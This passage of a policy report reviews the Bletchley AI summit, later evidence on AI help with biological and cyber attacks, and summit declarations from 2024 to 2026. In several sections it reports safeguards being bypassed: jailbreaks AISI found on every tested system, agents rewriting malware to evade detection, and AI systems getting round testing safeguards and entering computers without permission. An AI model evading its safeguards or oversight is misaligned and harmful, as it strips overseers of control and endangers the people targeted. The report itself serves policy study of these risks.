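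They also applied the six steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair the flaws first. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone and cause harm that victims had few ways to prevent. By this method, the danger with the strongest evidence at the time was one that campaigners concerned with present harms had raised and that the governments at Bletchley did not name.

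Kapoor and colleagues openly based their low rating for security flaws on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 Hassabis was describing AI-driven cyber risks to Axios as "warning shots", so a rating from early 2024 is a poor guide to later models.

### Binding duties and the risk of extinction

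The last group of critics wanted more from the governments. Caetano and Simpson-Young had hoped the summit would create a shared sense of urgency about getting major nations, including China and the United States, to agree on the minimum needed to manage misuse and loss of control. They proposed a working group to design a small international body that would write safety standards for frontier AI and certify each country's regulations against them. They also wanted "liability" to be prominent in the discussions. The countries at Bletchley created no such body, and the Declaration does not contain the word "liability".

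Critics of the focus on frontier AI also wanted binding rules, even though they disagreed with others about which risks came first. Kak called the companies' voluntary agreement on testing "fragile" and said it would remain so until lawmakers wrote it into national regulation. She asked why a company would change a product against its own commercial interests, and she wanted real consequences when tests uncovered harm.

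The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that many AI researchers and public figures signed in 2023, begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The governments at Bletchley instead wrote of "catastrophic" harm and did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* was still impressed by the number and importance of the declaration's signatories, and hoped that stronger agreements "with teeth" would follow.

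Delegates discussed extreme outcomes more openly in the third roundtable, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo. According to the UK government's summary, they agreed that current models posed no existential risk and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI that was "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Participants therefore linked the worst outcomes to misuse as well as to systems acting on their own.

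Delegates also discussed whether governments might need to restrict, or even pause, some kinds of frontier development so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while safety research continued. Whether this worked would depend on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from evading the rules. The UK published these points as chair, and no country formally endorsed them. Even so, delegates could seriously discuss a pause on the day the governments released a declaration that contained no restrictions.

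Defenders of the Declaration usually point out that the United States and China both had to accept it. Their public positions overlapped on testing and human control, but not on access to technology. A binding treaty would also have needed a precise definition of the models it covered, company inspections and penalties for violations. Neither country seems likely to have accepted foreign inspectors in its leading AI laboratories after a few weeks of drafting. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the agreement "tremendously heartening", with signatories from Kenya to the United States to China, but said the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He wanted the next summit to agree on international standards and monitoring, and to decide which standards countries could set for themselves.

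This defence only partly explains the lack of binding duties. China did not join the smaller group that met on 2 November, yet that group's statement on testing was also voluntary. The United States had no general AI law for a treaty to build on, and Sunak had argued against early legislation. The declaration would probably not have been much stronger without China.

It is also unclear whether China was the obstacle to naming extinction. Scoop's *Rishi Sunak’s AI Pitch* reports that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement that expressed more concern about existential risk than the Declaration did. They were not speaking for their government, but their signatures suggest that the subject was familiar to Chinese experts. A simpler explanation is that "catastrophic" harm includes extinction without requiring a sceptical government to affirm that risk, and the experts in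 the third roundtable had not settled the question either.

Even in a non-binding text, the governments could have set a deadline for each to publish its testing plans, or agreed to tell one another when a test revealed a serious danger. Neither step would have required a treaty or agreement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists warned in the journal *Science* that governments had done too little in the six months since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). More than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts later called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. Their demand for verifiable limits went well beyond the Declaration,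 which gives no country a way to check on another, but they still wanted to build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

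## What later testing found about the risks named in 2023

In October 2023 British officials could not say whether a chatbot helped a would-be attacker in biology more than web search did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the first controlled comparisons, which OpenAI and RAND published in January 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Those with access to GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. In RAND's exercise, people playing attackers drew up plans with or without a language model, and the viability of the plans did not differ significantly either.

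Both studies dealt with information and plans, not laboratory work. A study of 100 people can miss a small effect, so the results do not rule out some help from the models. But they were consistent with the caution in the UK's papers, and did not support Matt Clifford's June 2023 claim that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons.

In tests since then, newer models have helped novices a great deal with questions and written plans, but they helped much less in the largest published trial in a real laboratory.

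### Questions and written plans

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overall account of two years of testing on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI reported that people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models from 2022 consistently scored lower. Models first overtook the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score.

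AISI also tested how well models advise on experiments that go wrong. A model first beat human experts at this in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. By then, some models could diagnose problems from photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies in a dish.

These are tests of models on their own. To measure how much models help people, AISI asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can make the difference in success rates sound larger than it is. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the group with a model succeeded, not 94%. The gain is still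 large, and much larger than any in the January 2024 studies.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar pattern in work done entirely at a computer. They recruited 57 novices. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with models or without them throughout. Across eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets where they could be compared. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

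The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not using the models' full capabilities, and uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same.

In 2023 officials had also suggested that models could direct laboratory robots. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this and two other tasks, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The first task was to write code for liquid-handling robots. In three validation experiments, a robot running an OpenAI model's code assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The second task was to design DNA fragments, and the third was to evade the screening of DNA orders, which biosecurity researchers in 2023 had wanted governments to strengthen. Screening that stops a novice using a chatbot may therefore need improvement to stop one using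 a capable agent.

Some published trials are too small to support firm conclusions. Reflection compared how well its Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as hypothetical, with few participants, no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. A comparison with Kimi K3 can show whether Beam is more dangerous than a model people already have, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet.

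### Work in a real laboratory

METR (2026) noted that in early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such scores did not settle whether a novice using AI could do anything new at a laboratory bench. *International AI Safety Report 2026* continues the "State of the Science" review that governments backed at Bletchley. Later researchers cite it, among other works, for the point that little research had examined whether high scores translate into physical laboratory work.

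Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters (77 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions, and those assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

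Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group thought less of the models by the end than in the second week.

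So few participants finished that the trial could not rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The models tested therefore probably did not triple a novice's chances, but they may well have doubled them.

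A later analysis suggests that poor hands-on technique explains less of the low completion rate than it first appeared to. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the task of joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them made the correct product, so technique looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

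The models had often given bad advice on this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be somewhat high as a measure of hands-on skill, since the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Still, part of the barrier in 2025 was the poor quality of the models, and that part has been shrinking.

The barrier posed by manual skill may also be weaker than many people assumed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. This makes the underlying danger look greater, but it does not show uplift from AI,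 because those people succeeded without it.

AISI has reported better results for novices, which is worrying if they intend harm. In its internal studies, people without experience could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use did not predict success. The trial is better evidence because AISI gave no figures with its claim, and persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks. However, the trial tested models that are now well over a year old.

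### Cyber-attacks

Testers can measure hacking ability directly on real computers, whereas a written biology protocol may not work in a laboratory. Models' hacking results have improved quickly and consistently. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of professional experience. By late 2025, they completed half. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

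AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. This rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

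An intruder has to combine many skills, but short tasks test only one at a time, so AISI built a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level tasks but failed on a second simulation that includes industrial control equipment. The following month AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

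The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff were watching for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended organisations by itself once inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

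Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos excessive, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it does little to reduce concern about the danger, because it means at least two companies had built models with similar abilities. Companies have released stronger models since.

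### The attack on HAWK

In 2023 the UK government was unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Work that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows why the same result can count as help for either side. The work concerned HAWK, a digital signature method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. A team that included Leiden University researchers had designed HAWK to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard.

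The digital signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several copies of the model worked together, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure on which HAWK depends. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but short keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and it would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength.

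Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody lost any protection. Anthropic told the designers about the weakness in June, before publishing, and they withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). This is how the review of a proposed standard should work. If HAWK had already been protecting banks, a criminal who found the same weakness could have secretly used it against HAWK's smallest keys.

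The model did the same thing in both cases, so a test of its ability could not distinguish them. The cases differ in who runs the model, whether they disclose the result, and whether anyone can replace the faulty method in time. Defenders also have to check the model's results. In a related project on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, the model found an improved attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

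### From ability to actual attacks

Whether someone uses a model's abilities to cause harm depends on motive, money, access and the chance of being caught. Tests of the model measure none of these, so evidence of actual misuse has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's investigations of people who had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

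In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected its malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. In another, criminals broke into a software company and stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In most of the cyber cases Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

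The attackers in these cases used ordinary Claude models, not the more capable Mythos or Fable series. A model can therefore be useful to criminals even if it is not among the most capable. The first case also shows a drawback of the summit's focus on non-state actors, because government hackers can use the same help.

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The spies and criminals had done similar things before they had AI, and without a comparison group, Anthropic can only estimate how much faster or more widely they worked with it.

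Its biological cases are much harder to judge. Anthropic describes five, including a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could help people prepare for an outbreak or help someone cause one. Anthropic does not claim any of the scientists intended harm, and it acknowledges that evaluations cannot show that anyone would use a model's abilities to develop weapons.

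The people in all five cases were working scientists, several with state support. Most published uplift studies have tested novices, because the fear in 2023 was that AI would let many more people attempt an attack. If trained scientists are the more worrying users, those studies tested the wrong group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

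Even a large effect in a laboratory need not produce an equal increase in attacks. Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it allows for the many other things an attacker would need.

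### Safeguards

In 2023 simple jailbreaks often defeated a model's safeguards. The best safeguards have since improved a great deal, but AISI still found an attack on every system it tested that worked on a wide range of prohibited biological questions. When it compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find such an attack on the first and more than seven hours on the second. A novice would probably need far longer.

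The improvement has also been uneven. Companies have concentrated their safeguards on biological misuse, and AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected, so the strength of a safeguard seems to depend mainly on how much effort the developer puts into it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use biology.

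A determined user blocked by a strong safeguard on one model may switch to another. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a service that gave researchers unauthorised access to Claude was built to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. This limits what any single company can achieve, though the user is still worse off if the other model is less capable.

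Users of open-weight models can remove refusals and filters, so the remaining option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as the UK's 2023 guidance had suggested. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with material on cyber-attacks for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The method therefore removed only a small part of the new model's ability, perhaps because hacking relies on the general programming skill that makes a model useful. The method may work better in biology, where some dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but AISI thought it was still unclear how precisely developers could remove one ability without damaging others.

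### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

In the table, "early" means that someone expected a development sooner than it came, and "late" that it came sooner than expected.

| Claim or forecast in 2023 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current models have a limited effect on biological risk | No significant gain in the first comparisons with the internet | Right |
| Future models will know more and make more complex plans | Models beat experts on biology questions; novices write better protocols with AI | Right |
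| Better models and automation may soon lower some laboratory barriers | Some faster progress in 2025, but no more completed work | Partly right; little evidence yet on 2026 models |
| Within two years, models could contribute to attacks that kill many people | No known attack of this kind; no clear laboratory uplift for novices in mid-2025 | Probably early |
| Cyber-attacks will become faster, larger and more effective by 2025 | Spies and criminals automate much of their work | Right in direction; size unknown |
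| AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | First complete attack on a simulated network in April 2026 | Right, but soon out of date |
| Developers combine systems into capable, independent agents in the late 2020s (a scenario) | Attackers were using freely available agent software by 2026 | Late |
| Terrorists try to develop biological weapons with AI tools in 2030 (a scenario) | None of the studies tests this | Untested |
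| The balance between attack and defence is uncertain | AI finds flaws for both sides | Still uncertain |

The verdict on Clifford's two-year forecast is the least certain. "Contribute" could mean anything from checking a fact to guiding an entire project, and the trial that ended in August 2025, a little over two years after the forecast, measured only what novices could do. A model might have helped an expert without anyone detecting it. The two scenarios also deserve some leniency, because the Government Office for Science had said they were not predictions.

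Officials were most accurate where they were most cautious. In Annex B they placed cyber-attacks among the most likely risks to 2025 and weapons last of the six main risks. Later evidence fits that order better than the order in Sunak's speech, which began with chemical and biological weapons. Public testing has covered chemical weapons less than hacking or biological weapons. AISI's chemistry questions measure knowledge, and none of the large uplift trials asked novices to do chemical work.

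For biology, the most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the 2025 trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models, though the trials are at an early stage.

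## How later summits and governments changed the wording, 2024 to 2026

Governments began to revise the wording agreed at Bletchley while researchers were still working out how much AI helped attackers. By early 2026 they had held three more summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and none of the resulting texts kept the concern about both cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul, ministers described biological and chemical weapons in much more detail than at Bletchley but left out hacking. In Paris and New Delhi, governments mentioned neither. A declaration in November 2026 included both subjects again, but the United States, China and India did not sign it.

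### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same group had endorsed the statement on testing at Bletchley Park, and China was again not part of it. The declaration called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and did not name any kind of misuse.

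The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the next day, was much more specific. China again did not sign, and neither did Brazil or Ireland, although all three had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not agreed to that declaration, signed this statement.

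The ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. At Bletchley, governments had referred only to "biotechnology". The new wording specifies the harm and who might cause it, and it covers chemical weapons again. "Meaningfully assist" also comes close to requiring uplift, since a model that only repeats search engine results would hardly meet that standard.

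The ministers could probably be this precise because states had already agreed on most of the language elsewhere. They cited the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep such weapons and their "means of delivery" away from non-state actors. They also promised to act only "in accordance with each state's obligations". This qualification suited Israel, which signed the statement but has never joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

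The ministers had no treaty with similar language on hacking to draw on, and the word "cyber" does not appear in their statement. They did mention a model's robustness against malicious attacks, but this refers to attacks on the model itself, not to its use in attacking others, such as a hospital. They gave no reason for the omission. Their statement was more specific about biological misuse than about hacking, although the evidence for biological misuse was weaker. By May 2024 criminals were already using AI for scams, while the first controlled studies of biological planning had found no significant benefit from using AI.

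The statement is also more explicit about loss of control. While drafting the Bletchley Declaration, governments had removed a clause about AI systems that seek influence. In Seoul the ministers described systems that "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. China's absence is only weak evidence that it had insisted on the milder wording in 2023, because the other governments had had six more months to discuss the subject, and an interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley had just appeared.

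The ministers had broader priorities. They began their section on safety by promising to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks", the phrase Vice President Harris had used in London to argue for attention to everyday harms.

In the most ambitious part of their text, the ministers planned to work out the threshold at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe if nobody reduced it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave the building of biological and chemical weapons as its example of what the thresholds would cover. At Bletchley, the countries had not settled how much of a dangerous ability was too much, and this was the first joint plan to do so.

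### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed on the first day of the summit to set their own risk thresholds. Each would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by "bad actors", and for deciding when a severe risk was intolerable. The companies listed in the UK government's announcement include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

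Unlike the governments, the companies also said what they would do if a model's risks were too high. Each agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Zhipu.ai therefore accepted a stricter commitment than any in the summit texts that the Chinese government had signed. Only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind when the Bletchley summit met. More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.

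The weakness is that each company decides for itself what is intolerable. If one developer refused to release a model that doubled the number of successful frauds, and a competitor with a higher threshold released one with the same effect, both would have kept their promise. The ministers' plan mattered because common thresholds from governments would have solved this problem.

### Paris, February 2025

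France called its meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The final statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet, and its priorities were wider access to AI, fair competition, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. Governments did not agree on common thresholds at the summit.

In the Paris statement's passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The Bletchley Declaration had put less emphasis on disinformation than on cybersecurity and biotechnology. Of those three concerns, only disinformation remained in the Paris statement, which has no passage on the deliberate misuse of AI for hacking or weapons.

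Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* reports that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks, and that India, China, more than 50 other countries and the European Commission signed its statement. The United States and the UK, which had led the work on testing, refused to sign.

A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but refused to sign because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson denied that Britain was following the United States, and pointed out that it had signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit.

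The UK's complaint about national security was consistent with its position since 2023, because the statement omitted the risks that the UK's testing programme was built around. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK wrote and promoted, created no institution and left each country to choose its own policies.

The US government seems to have published no comparable explanation of its decision. The best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, and said his subject was opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

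Vance did talk about misuse, but he blamed governments for it. He accused hostile foreign powers of using AI for surveillance and censorship, and promised to protect American AI and computer chips from theft. The UK had kept the discussion at Bletchley to criminals and terrorists, partly so that China could take part, but Vance had no such reason to avoid accusing governments.

The two countries refused the same text for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more on security threats, while the United States objected to international rule-making that a stronger text might have encouraged.

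### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. The government's examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

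Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was mostly true, because by February 2024 the institute already had separate misuse research on hacking and on chemical and biological capabilities. But its founding paper had also made effects on society a priority, and at Bletchley the Taskforce had demonstrated bias in a model's career advice. The institute no longer prioritised such work after the renaming.

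The new remit was narrower than the Bletchley Declaration, in which the countries had called fairness and bias critically important. But the UK's September 2023 introduction to the summit had left bias and discrimination to other forums and concentrated on misuse and loss of control. Compared with that paper, the government was returning to its original plan after a period of promising more.

The institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. "Security" brings hackers and terrorists to mind, and ministers gave misuse more prominence when describing the institute, but it kept its research on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

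The United States made a sharper change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would defend American interests against "burdensome" foreign rules and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

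CAISI was still to test models for national security risks. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" ones and gave three examples: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not list loss of control. The first two examples closely match the Bletchley Declaration's pair, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Britain and the United States had both changed government since Bletchley, and both took the word "safety" out of their institute's name, but both kept testing for cyber and biological misuse. These are probably the easiest parts of AI safety for a government that dislikes regulation to accept, because states already try to keep weapons from terrorists and defend computer networks. But "demonstrable" could be a demanding condition. When Lutnick's department chose the word, the large trial of novices in a biology laboratory had not finished, and it later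 found no clear benefit from AI. An official who insisted on proof of harm could have justified giving biology a low priority.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the next summit in New Delhi and organised it around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has one short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI". It does not mention misuse, cyber-attacks, or biological or chemical weapons.

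At Bletchley in 2023, the governments called "deepening our understanding" of frontier risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The later phrase refers to security aspects instead of risks and does not call the work urgent.

They also recognised the importance of "security in AI systems". As in the British white paper of March 2023, this seems to mean protecting the systems from attack, not preventing people from misusing them.

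In the New Delhi declaration, governments preferred "industry-led voluntary measures" and new collections of shared tools, which they repeatedly described as voluntary. They also wrote that open-source applications could help AI spread "where appropriate". The Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned open release. The New Delhi statement on open source appeared in a paragraph about economic growth, without the warning about misuse that delegates at Bletchley had wanted to discuss.

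A revised draft of 10 February, eight days before the summit opened, has the same mildly worded paragraph on security, so the wording was not a last-minute concession. EU delegations received the draft as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Earlier drafts may have used stronger language.

The first published list of the New Delhi Declaration's supporters has 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are not on it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an entry on an Indian public information portal, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

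The UK's decision to sign the New Delhi Declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris a year earlier. It objected in 2025 that the Paris text neglected national security, and the same objection should have applied to the New Delhi text. The UK may have thought the declaration too weak to be worth a quarrel with India, or may have decided to pursue security through smaller groups. Signing was more consistent for the United States, because the declaration respects "national sovereignty" and asks for little that could lead to binding rules.

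### Hacking returns to the agenda

Two months after New Delhi, the British institute tested the first model to complete an entire attack on its simulated company network. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned on 22 June that the most advanced AI was about to make offensive hacking far more powerful and that the threat required urgent action. The Trump administration, which had rejected the Paris statement, was thus willing to endorse a text on cyber misuse when the partners were its closest intelligence allies.

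In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission treated hacking as a problem of control rather than misuse. Their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), responded to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real computer systems without permission. Its description of these incidents doesn't mention anyone telling the AI to attack. The Bletchley Declaration had allowed for this possibility by expressing concern about both misuse and control in cybersecurity.

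The leaders did not mention biological weapons or misuse by people in general. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and suggested that UN members consider a new institution that could set standards and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. Supporters included Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. When Finland published the list, it was still open to new supporters and did not include the United States, China, the UK, France or India.

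Two days later, on 23 September, experts and company executives addressed the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. The UK's two categories of 2023 did not include the concentration of power, although critics of the summit had raised it at the time.

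Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be easy to sign and would change little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any method. The convention has no inspection system, so Amodei's second proposal, for ways to evaluate models and verify what states and companies do, could matter more than the ban.

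Smaller partnerships continued alongside these appeals. In October the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to share information about frontier risks and consider joint evaluations and staff exchanges. Their institutes worked on the same problems, although Canada's still had "Safety" in its name and the UK's did not.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

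The first declaration after Bletchley to name both cyber and biological misuse came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains". They gave equal weight to the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control".

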